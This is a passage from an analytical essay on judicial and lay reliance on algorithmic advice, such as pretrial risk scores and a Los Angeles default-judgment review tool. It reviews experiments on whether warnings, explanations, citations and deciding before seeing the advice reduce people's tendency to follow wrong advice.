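These totals also show whether people followed the right advice. With only two possible answers, exactly one side is right in every disagreement. The program's lead in accuracy must therefore equal the number of disagreements it won minus the number it lost. Before the advice, there were 1,458 disagreements and the program was ahead by 7.8% of all answers, or about 402. That means it was right in about 930 disagreements and wrong in about 528. The same calculation for the final answers gives the second column:

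| | Before the advice | After the advice | Decrease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreements in which the program was right | about 930 | about 749 | 19% |
| Disagreements in which the program was wrong | about 528 | about 419 | 21% |

Overall, participants changed their answers to follow wrong advice as readily as right advice. Their accuracy improved only because the program was right more often than they were. About 160 of the 390 changes, or two in five, turned a right answer into a wrong one.

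Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found that participants agreed with the program more often when it was confident, and drew the more optimistic conclusion that people could sense how good the advice was. But participants might have reached the same answers without advice, because those cases were easy.

In a second study, participants learned after every case whether the defendant had reoffended. This is far more feedback than judges get, yet it did not change how participants used the advice. In a third study, paying people for correct answers did not change how they used the advice either, but paying them to follow it did. Judges are not paid to follow advice, but pressure to follow a tool could have a similar effect, for example if a judge had to justify every departure from it to a superior.

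Professionals seem to give algorithms more weight than they admit. Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues (2025), in *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals' Trust in Algorithms*, surveyed 1,019 Americans with experience in policing or law, about 3% of whom were judges. Participants estimated the chance that a defendant would commit another felony. They then saw another estimate, which came, they were told, from an algorithm, an experienced judge or a survey of people like themselves. The researchers measured its influence as

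weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|

The weight people give advice is measured by how far they move towards it, so someone who starts at 40%, reads advice of 60% and ends at 45% has given it a weight of 0.25. Most people trusted themselves more than anyone else, and 79% gave the advice a weight below 0.5. They gave an algorithm 6% more weight than a judge who offered the same estimate. When recommending sentence lengths, a task for which such algorithms are still rare, they gave the algorithm and the judge equal weight and relied more on prosecutors and probation officers.

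Participants' opinions of algorithms poorly predicted how much they followed the advice. One wrote that algorithms "aren't super reliable for human behaviors" but had changed every initial estimate to match the algorithm's. Another called algorithms good but gave the advice no weight. A judge's assurance that a score had little influence, like the one that led the court to uphold the sentence in *Loomis*, may be just as unreliable. However, the experiment measured only how far participants shifted their estimates toward the advice, so it can't show whether they followed wrong advice more than they should have.

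Watamura, Liu and Ioku (2025), in *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials*, studied lay jurors, who decide sentences together with professional judges in Japan. In two online experiments, 787 and 860 participants (after exclusions) read about a murder case in which the judge favoured prison and an AI favoured a suspended sentence, or the reverse. They gave their own view on a scale from 1 (suspended sentence) to 8 (prison).

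Whether the judge or the AI favoured prison made no significant difference to participants' answers. The facts of the case mattered much more: the average answer was 3.43 when a woman had killed a husband who abused her, and 5.20 when she had killed a husband whose chronic illness she was tired of. Watamura and colleagues interpret the lack of difference between the judge and the AI as equal deference to both. But every participant received two conflicting opinions and nobody decided without advice, so the result could just as well mean that participants ignored both.

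### Do judges rely too much on algorithms?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence "does not suggest over-reliance". They think it should calm legal scholars' fears of automation bias, and cite Romeo and Conti (2025) and Ruschemeier and Hondrich (2024) as examples of work on that bias. They base their conclusion mainly on frequent overrides, the null result in Dane County and the tool's declining influence in Virginia.

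The evidence counts strongly against one version of the fear, that judges simply adopt whatever the computer recommends. In both randomised trials, most disagreements between the judge and the PSA remained after the judge had seen it. Scholars who expect judges to defer widely to risk scores need to explain why this did not happen even in Utah, where judges had only a thin file and no hearing.

But frequent overrides don't rule out over-reliance in the strict sense. A judge can reject a tool's advice in half of all disagreements and still follow it in the cases where it is wrong. Participants in the Broward County experiment rejected most of the advice they disagreed with, but were no more likely to reject it when it was wrong than when it was right. It is still unclear whether judges are more discerning, because neither the Dane County error rates nor the Virginia trend shows whether the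 advice judges followed was right.

Generalising from these tools is also risky, because nearly all the field data come from American courts and simple risk scores. A judge in a bail hearing is used to estimating danger and has her own opinion before she looks at the score, whereas a clerk who checks thousands of default judgments may have no opinion before seeing the software's output. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi themselves note that workload affects how people respond to automated advice, and many courts buy software because their staff have too much work.

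None of these field studies tested a drafting tool, which is the largest gap in the evidence. A judge can reject a risk score without extra work but has to write new reasons after rejecting a draft, so the low deference to the PSA is weak evidence that deference to drafts would also be low.

A court could measure this much as Dane County did. The software would draft a decision in every case, but the judge would see the draft in only half of them, chosen at random. If rulings matched 80% of the hidden drafts and 95% of the visible ones, showing judges the drafts would have changed about 15% of outcomes. To find out how many of those changes were mistakes, experienced judges could review the cases where the ruling differed from the draft, along with a sample of those where they matched. The reviewers would not know which drafts the original judge had seen.

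## Whether warnings and explanations reduce mistaken deference

In the Broward County experiment, lay people gave up their own answers for wrong advice about as readily as for right advice. To try to keep judges from doing the same, courts can fairly easily attach a warning to a score, as Wisconsin does, or explain how the software produced it. A warning or explanation reduces mistaken deference only if it makes judges follow wrong advice less often without also making them follow right advice less often. Researchers have tested both, mostly on people who aren't lawyers.

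### Testing the *Loomis* warnings

Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021), in *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations*, tested the warnings that the Wisconsin Supreme Court requires. They recruited 878 lay Americans with jury experience and used fifty past cases in which they knew whether the defendant had reoffended within two years. Participants saw a machine's prediction, estimated the chance of reoffending and decided whether to grant bail.

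The warnings changed participants' estimates and confidence, but not their bail decisions, according to *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*, Max Planck Law's summary of the study. Participants also got no better at identifying defendants who went on to reoffend.

Warnings can lower a person's risk estimate without changing the bail decision, because bail is a yes-or-no question. Suppose a juror refuses bail whenever she puts the risk above 50%, and the warnings lower each of her estimates by 5 points. A defendant at 70% drops to 65% and stays in jail. The warnings change the outcome only for defendants she had put between 50% and 55%, and there may be very few of them. A judge whose estimates moved this way could truthfully say that she had taken the warnings into account, even if few of her decisions changed.

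Engel and Grgić-Hlača also ran several variations:

| Change to the experiment | Result |
|---|---|
| Warnings in plain language | Essentially the same |
| Plain language, plus information about the machine's low accuracy | Essentially the same |
| No decision of their own before seeing the prediction | Bail decisions still unaffected |
| More cases of violent crime | Essentially the same |
| Feedback, and payment for right answers | A small effect, at the edge of statistical significance |
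| Feedback, payment and strong graphical warnings | Participants followed the advice less, but did so when it was closer to the truth |

The warnings also failed in plain language, so it is unlikely that they failed only because the court had written them for lawyers. The version without a prior decision is the closest to a real hearing, where the judge has usually seen the score before she decides anything. The warnings didn't affect bail decisions in this version either, so they probably didn't fail because people were sticking to an earlier answer out of consistency.

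One weakness of the null result is that a warning can only reduce deference that exists, and lay people often defer very little. In the earlier experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants changed only 7.6% of their answers after seeing the advice. If the jurors in the later study were as reluctant to change their answers, the warnings might have more effect on a judge who follows scores closely. But the strong graphical warnings had some effect, so the jurors did follow the advice to some extent.

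The difference was in the wrong direction, which matters in the invented example of 100 cases. Without a warning, the judge there follows the tool in 60% of disagreements and makes 73 right decisions.

Suppose a warning makes her equally suspicious of all the tool's advice, and she follows it only 40% of the time when they disagree. The tool misleads her 6 times instead of 9, but she corrects only 8 errors instead of 12, and her total falls to 72 right decisions. A court might accept that if it thinks the mistakes a tool causes are worse than those the tool fails to prevent. Now suppose the warning puts her off good advice in particular, as the graphical warnings did. If she corrects 8 errors and the tool misleads her 8 times, she makes 70 right decisions, the same as without the tool.

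The *Loomis* notice is the same for every defendant, so it could hardly have helped anyone tell accurate scores from inaccurate ones. A defence lawyer may still find it useful to quote when arguing that the score deserves little weight.

### Readable models

An explanation at least differs from case to case. The simplest kind is a formula that the judge can read. Rudin argues for such formulas because a judge who knows which factors they leave out can consider those factors herself.

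Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) tested whether people make better use of a model when they can see how it works. Yao's *How XAI Explanation Formats Influence Human Judgment in AI-Assisted Misinformation Evaluation* (2026) summarises the study as showing that transparency can make people better at predicting a model's output without consistently making them better at noticing its errors. Mishra and colleagues cite it for the stronger conclusion that people who saw how the model had reached its prediction could be less likely to notice a large error, because they concentrated on the model's reasoning instead of the case.

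A judge who recalculates the shoplifter's PSA score will get the same result as the software, which may well reassure her. But the mistake is in the entry for his jail sentence. She can find it only by reading the old judgment, and recalculating the score leaves her less time for that.

The result is evidence against the hope that a readable formula alone will lead judges to spot bad scores. It is weaker evidence against Rudin's own argument, which depends on the judge having information that the formula leaves out. Participants in experiments often lack such information. In the Broward County experiment, for instance, they read only the defendant's sex, age, charge and criminal record. They had no case file or defence lawyer from which to learn that a defendant had missed a court date because he was in jail that day. Rudin could be right about judges who have a full file and time to read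 it.

Two experiments by Ben Green and Yiling Chen help separate the effect of a risk score from the effect of explaining it. In 2019 they asked people recruited on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to predict how defendants would behave if released before trial. Some participants saw a risk score and others did not. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that those with the score predicted more accurately, but did significantly worse than the algorithm alone. They made fewer false alarms about black and white defendants, although the score affected the two groups differently among high-risk defendants. So a score can improve lay predictions without any explanation, and an evaluator who compares an explained score with no score may credit the explanation for an improvement that came from the score.

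Green and Chen (2020) then studied the decisions of 2,140 lay participants acting as officials in two settings, one of which was government loans. In the loan setting, seeing a risk score made participants more cautious, and they gave out 8.3% less aid. The score apparently changed how they weighed risk against the other aims officials have to consider, so better predictions may not produce the better decisions policymakers expect.

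That is a different fault from following a wrong score, because a judge could understand every step of the formula behind a correct score and still give risk more weight than the law allows. Explaining the formula wouldn't correct this, and might make it worse by keeping her attention on risk. A reminder of the legal test might help more, though Green and Chen's result doesn't show that it would.

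### Explanations and the rate of following wrong advice

When a model is too complicated to read, people get an explanation of its output instead. Bansal and colleagues (2021) compared such explanations with a fairly strong alternative, showing only the recommendation and how confident the AI was. Yao reports that explanations made people more likely to accept the recommendation whether or not it was right, and did not improve their performance.

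Three other experiments make it possible to compare how often people followed wrong advice with and without the extra information:

| Experiment | What some participants also saw | Followed wrong advice without it | Followed wrong advice with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews (Schemmer and colleagues) | The words that weighed most in the prediction | 28% | 31% |
| Used-car prices (Mishra and colleagues) | Written reasons for the advice | 60.0% | 62.3% |
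| Used-car prices (Mishra and colleagues) | Separate verdicts from the photographs and the specifications | 58.1% | 64.2% |
| True and false news items (Yao) | The words that weighed most in the prediction | about 61% | about 61% |

The figures can be compared fairly within each row but not between rows, because the hotel figures count only cases in which the participant had first given the right answer alone, while the others also include people who would have made the same mistake unaided. No row shows a fall, and the increase for the separate verdicts is the only difference that is probably not due to chance.

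Yao's experiment, a master's thesis from Leiden University, deserves the least weight. It used SHAP to highlight the words, and participants judged each news item before and after seeing the advice. But each condition had few cases of wrong advice, and the statistical models gave only limited evidence of any difference between conditions. The matching figures of 61% could mean that highlighting has no effect, or that its effect was too small for the experiment to detect.

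The used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues had 240 participants, all adults in Germany or Austria who had experience of buying or assessing used cars but were not professional dealers. Each participant looked at 16 advertisements, with photographs and specifications, and decided whether the asking price was reasonable or too high. Three automotive experts had already determined the correct answers. Participants received advice from OpenAI's language model GPT-5.1, and the researchers chose the cars so that its advice was correct for three-quarters of them. Half of the participants also read the model's reasons.

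Giving reasons for the advice raised how often participants followed it when it was right from 69.9% to 74.6%. When the advice was wrong, participants overrode it 40.0% of the time without reasons and 37.7% with them. Final accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points.

The data appear to show, but don't establish, that explanations helped people follow good advice and did almost no harm when the advice was bad. Only a quarter of the advice was wrong, so the estimate for those cases is imprecise. Converted to percentages, its margin of error allows an override rate with explanations of anywhere from about 32% to 44%. Mishra and colleagues also tested directly whether explanations affected responses to right and wrong advice differently, and found no significant difference. They conclude that explanations made the advice more persuasive without making its errors easier to detect.

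The pattern is clearest when people who saw only the advice are compared with people who saw everything, meaning the reasons and the separate verdicts from photographs and specifications:

| | Advice only | Advice with reasons and separate verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Followed wrong advice | 56.2% | 64.6% |
| Right decisions | 61.8% | 66.9% |

Participants followed correct advice 9.6 percentage points more often and incorrect advice 8.4 points more often. Their decisions improved only because the tool was right three times as often as it was wrong.

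A court can't count on that ratio, even with a respectable tool. In the hypothetical pretrial score described earlier, 65 of every 100 released defendants with 4 points came back to court, although their files were labeled "high risk". If judges responded to a fuller display as the car buyers did, they would make about 3 more right decisions for every 100 such defendants and about 5 more wrong ones, most of which would probably be unnecessary detentions. The same display could improve decisions about defendants with low scores, where the label is usually right, so the harm would not show up in an average over all defendants.

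Showing participants the separate verdicts changed their behaviour only when the verdicts agreed. Participants then overrode wrong advice 25.0% of the time, compared with 37.5% when the verdicts were not shown. Mishra and colleagues had expected the verdicts to help when the photographs suggested one answer and the specifications another, since a visible conflict would warn people to look more closely. But in those cases participants overrode wrong advice 46.7% of the time with the separate verdicts and 46.2% without them.

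Participants seem to have treated two matching verdicts as independent evidence, although both came from the same model and could share its mistakes. The tool was no more accurate when the verdicts matched. The PSA could mislead a judge in the same way. A missed court date raises both the court-date score and the new-arrest score, so a judge who sees two high scores may think each confirms the other when both partly reflect the same missed date.

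Mishra and colleagues also found that more than two-thirds of all overrides rejected correct advice, so overriding was more likely to introduce an error than to correct one. This is a good reason not to measure a warning's success by how often people reject the tool's advice.

In an experiment closer to legal work, Chaleshtori and colleagues (2024) asked people to check legal claims with AI advice, and gave some of them highlighted passages or examples that had influenced the model. According to Yao, neither kind of explanation consistently improved decisions compared with showing only the model's prediction and confidence.

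The type of explanation may matter. Yao also describes experiments by Chen and colleagues (2023) in which example-based explanations led to less over-reliance than feature-based ones, but warns against generalising from those tasks. The caution seems right, because in the experiment on explanation styles described earlier, people who saw examples kept their own right answers less often than people who saw no explanation.

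### What the meta-analyses add

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments, so one unusual task is less likely to distort its result. Schemmer and colleagues published one in 2022, separate from their hotel-review experiment. According to Mishra and colleagues' summary, AI assistance improved people's performance on average, but adding an explanation to the AI's prediction brought no further improvement.

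Explanations may still affect people's decisions. If an explanation simply makes people follow a tool more often, their accuracy will rise where the tool is better than they are, as with the used cars, and fall where it is worse. An average over both kinds of experiment could be close to zero even if the explanation had a considerable effect in every one. To learn which kind of experiment resembles its own situation, a court would have to measure the accuracy of its judges and its tool separately.

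Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) found that, across 106 experiments, people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI working alone.

That result is consistent with AI advice improving people's decisions. In the example of 100 cases, the tool raises the judge from 70 right decisions to 73, but the combination still fails this standard because the tool alone gets 75 right. The meta-analysis suggests that people seldom tell good advice from bad well enough to outperform both the tool and their own unaided judgment.

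Neither average separately measures how people respond to wrong advice, which is what matters most for undue influence. Still, given these averages, the burden of proof is on anyone who claims that a particular explanation will make judges better at rejecting errors. A supplier could meet that burden with an experiment that measures how often people follow wrong advice with and without the explanation.

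### Why explanations persuade

Explanations might increase deference for several reasons, and they call for different remedies.

People may treat an explanation as a sign of competence, whatever reasons it gives. The most direct evidence is work by Eiband and colleagues (2019), cited by Mishra and colleagues, showing that "placebic" explanations, which have no useful content, can increase trust. Bansal's result also fits, because a general impression of competence would make people accept wrong advice along with right advice. However, the placebic result concerns trust, and in Kennedy and colleagues' survey of police and legal professionals, respondents' opinions of algorithms poorly predicted how far they followed them.

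An explanation may also distract people from the case. This is the usual interpretation of the experiments on readable models, in which people who could see the model's workings were worse at noticing large mistakes. If information overload is the main problem, a shorter explanation should help. The used-car experiment gives mixed evidence for overload. People who had the most to read were the worst at catching wrong advice, as overload would lead us to expect, but they also made the most correct decisions.

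The most convincing explanation, I would argue on the evidence, is simply that people have no independent way to check the advice.

Fok and Weld (2024) argue that explanations help mainly when they let a person verify the answer. The explanations in the used-car experiment described how the model reached its verdict but gave participants no further evidence about the car, so a buyer who didn't know what such a car should cost still didn't know after reading them.

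An exception supports this account. Kim and colleagues (2025) studied language models' explanations, some of which contradicted themselves. According to Mishra and colleagues, these inconsistencies reduced reliance specifically on wrong answers. A reader can notice a contradiction without knowing the right answer, so these explanations contained something she could check. If a memo calls a defendant a first offender on one page and cites his earlier conviction on another, a judge can see that something is wrong before she opens the file, though a wrong but consistent memo would give her no such clue.

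By this reasoning, the content of an explanation matters more than its length or clarity. A judge can check a claim about the defendant, such as "He missed court on 3 March", against the record, and might find that he was in jail that day. She can't test a claim about the model, such as "Prior arrests contributed 15 points".

Even a checkable explanation is an imperfect guide to whether the advice is correct. Morrison and colleagues (2025), whose work Yao describes, point out that an explanation can be wrong when the prediction is right, and that this affects how people rely on it. A judge who finds a false statement in a memo might reject a conclusion that was correct for other reasons. That may be acceptable in court, since a judge shouldn't adopt false reasons even for a correct result.

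### From lay people to judges

A limited search found no experiment that gave sitting judges the same algorithmic advice with and without a warning or an explanation. The trials in Dane County and Utah varied whether judges saw the PSA, not whether anyone explained it to them. Any conclusion about how explanations affect judges therefore rests on studies of other people doing other tasks.

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues chose lay participants because they feared that differences among judges would distort the results. Judges vary in their experience with such tools, the cases they usually hear and their courts' attitudes to bail. This concern is reasonable when comparing courts, but weaker when an experiment randomly assigns judges within the same court, because chance would spread their differences across the groups. The greater obstacle is probably finding enough judges who are willing to take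 part.

The lay results may still be informative. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions and its Analysis* (2021) accepts that lay participants only make predictions, whereas experts make decisions, but argues that such studies can reveal general features of how people work with algorithms. An experiment can also imitate one part of a judge's situation, such as deciding on someone else's behalf or having to justify a departure from a rule, though imitating all the parts together is much harder.

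Legal training doesn't seem to protect people from the underlying biases. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list a study by Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006) on how irrelevant numbers influence legal experts' sentencing decisions. If an irrelevant number can affect an expert, a risk score probably can too. Technical training doesn't fully protect people either. Yao cites a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues in which data scientists sometimes trusted SHAP and similar tools too much and misused them. A short course for judges on how to read SHAP charts may therefore achieve little.

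Knowledge of the subject is more promising. In the used-car experiment, participants who knew more about cars were more likely to override wrong advice. Judges know the law, so they may be better than lay readers at spotting a misapplied rule in a draft. They have less of an advantage with risk scores because they get little feedback on their own predictions. Expertise could therefore make explanations more useful for drafts than for scores, though no experiment described here has compared the two.

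The direction of the program's errors also matters. In the Broward County experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, three-quarters of the program's errors were predictions that someone would not reoffend when they did, so participants who followed wrong advice were mostly too lenient. The PSA in Dane County tended to err toward harshness. Lay people may reject unduly harsh recommendations more easily than unduly lenient ones, or the reverse, and elected judges may have their own reasons to prefer caution.

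Judges also work under conditions that experiments rarely reproduce, such as argument from both sides and review by a higher court. Default judgments and the Utah bail decisions are made without argument from both sides, so the experiments may be a better guide to such decisions than to contested trials.

A court could test an explanation by showing judges the score in every case and the explanation in a randomly chosen half. The test would have to be large. Suppose judges follow wrong advice 60% of the time and the explanation reduces this to 55%. The court would need about 1,500 cases of wrong advice in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. If the tool is wrong in 30% of cases, the two groups together would need about 10,000 cases, slightly more than the whole Utah trial. The court would need even more cases if a few judges decided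 most of them, or if detention prevented researchers from learning whether the advice was wrong.

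## Ways of presenting advice that make errors easier to catch

If people follow wrong advice because they can't check it, a court could present the advice in a way that makes checking possible. On this verification account, an explanation helps when it makes checking the advice less work than deciding the case from scratch. Otherwise, a busy reader has little reason to check and may just accept the advice.

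### When checking is cheaper than deciding

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested this idea in five experiments with 731 people recruited online. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. Some participants also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze, and this route crossed a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

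In small and medium mazes, showing people a drawn route made no clear difference to how often they accepted wrong suggestions. In large mazes (50 squares by 50), people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong suggestions. Solving a small maze takes about as much effort as tracing a route through it, so the route saves no work, but solving a large maze takes far longer than checking a route.

Participants also accepted wrong suggestions more often when the route was given as written directions ("left, up, right") than when it was drawn, and about as often as when they got no explanation. When the drawn route turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, although only 15 people saw that version. Raising the bonus for each correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents made people more careful too.

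Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, perhaps without noticing. Suppose a court clerk needs a date that would take her five minutes to find in the file. A tool supplies the date but is wrong one time in ten, and she would do 20 minutes' work to avoid an error. Checking is then worth 0.1 × 20 = 2 minutes of her time on average. She won't spend five minutes searching the file, but if the tool cites the page, she will spend half a minute checking it. If the tool improves to one error in 50, checking is worth only 0.4 minutes, and she stops checking even the citation.

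Fok and Weld, in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), support the verification account with 29 published results. They checked whether a person given an AI's advice with an explanation did better than either the person or the AI alone. In 21 results the person did not, and in three the person did just as well without the explanation. In the remaining five, the person did better than either alone, and the explanation helped people verify the answer. The 21 include all four results about predicting defendants' behaviour.

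The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they classified which explanations allowed verification. The five successes also came from tasks with definite answers, such as mazes and trivia.

If people really can verify advice, even a poor tool is useful. Take a task with many possible answers, in which a person is right with probability *h* and the tool with probability *a*. If she can always tell whether the tool is right, and solves the problem herself when it is wrong, she is right with probability

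*a* + (1 − *a*) × *h*.

With *h* = 80% and *a* = 10%, the result is 82%. The formula assumes that checking is perfect and that the tool is no more likely to be right on the cases she finds easy.

Fok and Weld also argue that, for a single decision, being able to verify advice matters more than having a faithful account of how the model produced it. This is convincing for a clerk who only needs the right page, but less convincing for a defendant who suspects that the model relied on his address, because he can't find that out by checking that one answer is correct.

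### A date in the file and a prediction

In California, a debt buyer (a company that buys other companies' unpaid debts) must generally sue within four years of the last payment. If a tool reports that the last payment was on 4 December 2022 and cites page 2 of the complaint, a clerk can check the date on that page. A judge can check the inputs to a risk score but can't look up whether the prediction is correct, and correct inputs do not guarantee that it is.

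Fok and Weld accept that explanations can do little about this uncertainty, and they object to judging reliance on a prediction by what happened afterwards. Two loan applicants with identical data might get the same prediction, and then only one repays. It would be odd to say that following the advice was appropriate for only one of them. Fok and Weld would instead ask whether the person relied on whichever was more likely to be right given what was known at the time, their own judgment or the algorithm's.

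By that standard, a judge who is given a risk score needs to know the score's error rates for similar defendants more than how the model produced it. Despite the objection, outcomes can still be useful for research because, over hundreds of cases, they can show whether people follow the better predictions more often than the worse ones.

If a tool quotes a document, the clerk can easily check that the document exists. But if the tool reports that a document is missing, the clerk has to search the whole file to be sure, and debt files in Los Angeles average about 55 pages. A genuine quotation can also mislead if another page contradicts it.

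### From scanned file to recommendation

The Default Assistant, the Los Angeles tool for reviewing debt cases in which the defendant never answered, is the fullest example of this approach in court. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* describes how it works:

1. The software converts the scanned documents into text, keeping the layout of tables.
2. It stores each page separately, with a numerical summary of its content.
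3. For each legal question, it retrieves the 4 or 10 pages whose summaries match best.
4. A language model, GPT-4.1, picks out the quotations and tables that bear on the question.
5. The software looks for each of these in the file, replaces the model's version with an exact copy, and discards anything it can't find.
6. The model uses what remains to write "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied" and a short explanation with citations.
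7. The reviewer can open the original page behind each citation, usually with the passage highlighted.

The fifth step keeps invented quotations out of the evidence, but other mistakes can still get through. The model might misread a genuine quotation, or the conversion to text might turn a 3 into an 8. The reviewer could catch either mistake by looking at the page. But if the software never retrieved the important page, there may be nothing on the screen to alert her. The developers found such failures rare in the 20 cases they used to build the tool.

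Each requirement consists of smaller questions. For the last payment, the questions are whether the complaint gives a date, whether a sworn declaration supports that date, and whether the company sued in time. If the answer to any of them is no, the requirement is not met. The reviewer can see where the problem is, which she could not do from a single verdict on the whole case.

### The trial with law students

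The courts' own review misses some errors. The researchers audited 188 debt cases in which the Los Angeles court had granted default judgment. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment, 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount, and 32% had errors that the company should have corrected first.

Researchers tested the tool with 66 law students, giving them 80 minutes of training and randomly assigning them to work with or without the tool. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. Both groups had the same checklist and case files.

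| Requirement | Students alone | Students with the tool | Tool alone | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment and time limit | 78% | 88% | 87% | 34% |
| Balance of the debt | 86% | 95% | 94% | 30% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 92% | 89% | 31% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 93% | 92% | 18% |
| Agreement to the debt | 95% | 98% | 96% | 7% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 99% | 98% | 30% |
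| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90% | 91% | 93% | 24% |

The middle columns show accuracy percentages. On average, the tool raised students' accuracy by 5.3 percentage points, from about 88% to 94%, and reduced the time per requirement by 25.9%. The accuracy gains were statistically significant only for the first three requirements, which involve searching several pages for a particular fact. This fits the verification account, since those facts take the longest to find but are quick to confirm.

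Students using the tool also did slightly better than the tool alone on six of the seven requirements. The difference could be due to chance, but it is a hopeful exception to the usual finding that people working with AI do worse than whichever of the two does better alone.

Average accuracy does not fully show how much the absent defendant gains from the tool. In each group, 11 of the 204 reviews were of cases that the court should have rejected outright. Students caught 8 of these without the tool and 9 with it. They improved much more on inflated claims, catching 11 of 18 without the tool and 17 with it. Accuracy on that requirement still rose by only one percentage point, because students with the tool also made slightly more mistaken objections to valid requests. For the debtor's address, students caught 13 of 19 defects without the tool and 12 with it, so the higher accuracy on that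 requirement came entirely from fewer mistaken objections.

Students caught most of the tool's mistakes, but not all. For each requirement, the researchers counted how often students with the tool accepted a wrong recommendation on a point that students without it had judged correctly. This happened in only a few cases per requirement, and the gains from correct recommendations were larger. The count only approximates over-reliance, because the students with the tool and those without it were different people.

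The trial compared advice with citations to no advice, so it can't show how much the citations contributed. Students might have improved just as much with bare recommendations from a tool that was right about 93% of the time. Testing this would require a third group that saw the recommendations without the citations.

Court staff also have less time than the students took, at about four minutes per case. The reported savings imply that students spent nearly six minutes on the seven requirements without the tool and a little over four with it. Staff who are more rushed might gain more from having the evidence found for them, or they might stop opening that evidence. They also have far more experience than the students, who had just learned the task. The researchers plan a year-long study with the court, which could show whether people check less as they get used to the tool.

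### Do people read the evidence?

Citations help only readers who open them. In earlier studies that gave people links to outside sources, only 10–28% clicked on them, according to *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026). Warren and colleagues instead put the evidence inside the task. They asked 208 lay people to assess eight factual claims, each with an AI's verdict, which was wrong for half of the claims. Participants could open two documents beside each verdict and then had to choose between using the verdict and doing more research.

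One group saw only the verdict and how certain the AI was. Another also read reasons for the verdict, and a third read reasons for the AI's uncertainty, such as a conflict between the documents.

| | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | People who opened every document |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Reasons for the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

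The differences in how often the groups used the verdicts could be due to chance, but the drop in reading is clear. People apparently treated the written reasons as a substitute for some of the evidence. Whether that matters in court depends on how accurately the reasons summarise the file.

Warren and colleagues think that easy access to evidence may have kept the explanations from increasing over-reliance. That is plausible, but every group had the evidence, so the experiment can't confirm it. Participants could also choose "more research" without having to do any, while a clerk who rejects a recommendation has to do the work.

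Evidence can also mislead. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some participants took the presence of statistics as a sign of reliability. Court documents do identify their source, but a clerk might likewise trust a debt buyer's own declaration because it contains a precise figure.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing designs make people think before they can accept advice. Software might show a judge the score only after she records a provisional decision, or only after a delay. *To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Buçinca and colleagues, found that such designs significantly reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing explanations.

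In their summary of the experiment, Vasconcelos and colleagues report that participants also followed correct advice less often, and that they performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A court that lets judges choose their favourite design may therefore end up with one that protects defendants poorly. The improvement was greatest for people who enjoy demanding mental work, so it might be smaller for a judge at the end of a long list of hearings.

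Making a decision before seeing advice does not fully protect people from bad advice. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) re-examined an experiment in which lay people estimated defendants' risk and could then revise their estimates after seeing an algorithm's. In 36% of cases, the person's first estimate was better than the algorithm's. In about a third of those cases, seeing the algorithm's estimate made the person's final estimate worse.

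Recording a provisional decision also helps the defendant. If the judge first enters "release" and changes it to "detain" after seeing the score, the defendant's lawyer has evidence that the score influenced the decision. Without that record, an appeal court has only the judge's recollection, as in *Loomis*. But judges may resist this, or enter a cautious first decision so that they never appear to have changed their minds.

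### Showing advice only when it is likely to help

Noti and Chen asked whether software could withhold its advice when a person would judge more accurately without it. They trained a second model on 6,250 predictions that people had made without help. This model used the defendant's details, the algorithm's estimate and the person's own estimate to predict whether the algorithm's estimate was likely to be closer to the truth than the person's.

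They then tested the system on 1,096 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, each of whom assessed 50 defendants. Everyone gave their own estimate before seeing any advice. The second model showed the algorithm's estimate in 37% of cases, and showing or withholding it was the right decision 74% of the time. Always showing the estimate would have been right 42% of the time.

| When people saw the advice | Score | False alarms | Missed violations |
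|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | 52.6% | 36.3% |
| Always | 0.770 | 38.0% | 41.8% |
| At random times | 0.755 | 39.4% | 43.6% |
| When the second model expected it to help | 0.781 | 22.9% | 51.4% |

The score is 1 minus the squared error, so estimating a 30% chance of violation for a defendant who complies with his release terms earns 1 − 0.3² = 0.91. False alarms are the share of compliant defendants whom participants expected to violate their terms, and missed violations are the share of violators whom they expected to comply.

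Selective advice gave the best average score but also missed the most violations. Suppose 30 of every 100 defendants would violate their terms, roughly the rate in the underlying data. Constant advice would then lead to about 27 false alarms and 13 missed violations, and selective advice to about 16 false alarms and 15 missed violations. Many courts would welcome that tradeoff, but it is a choice about liberty and safety, and courts using the second model would be making it without anyone having argued for it.

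People also accepted advice far more readily when they saw it less often. They accepted it 73.5% of the time under the selective design, 68.3% when it appeared at random, and 30.5% when it always appeared. Because the rate was high even for random advice, they may have been responding more to its rarity than to its quality. If so, the second model's mistakes would be unusually harmful.

To train the second model in this design, a court would also need its judges' unaided estimates for many released defendants, and the model would add another calculation that a defendant can't easily follow. Judges would soon learn that the software shows no score when it predicts they will do well without one. A defence lawyer would need to know about withheld scores as well as displayed ones, since both could influence the decision.

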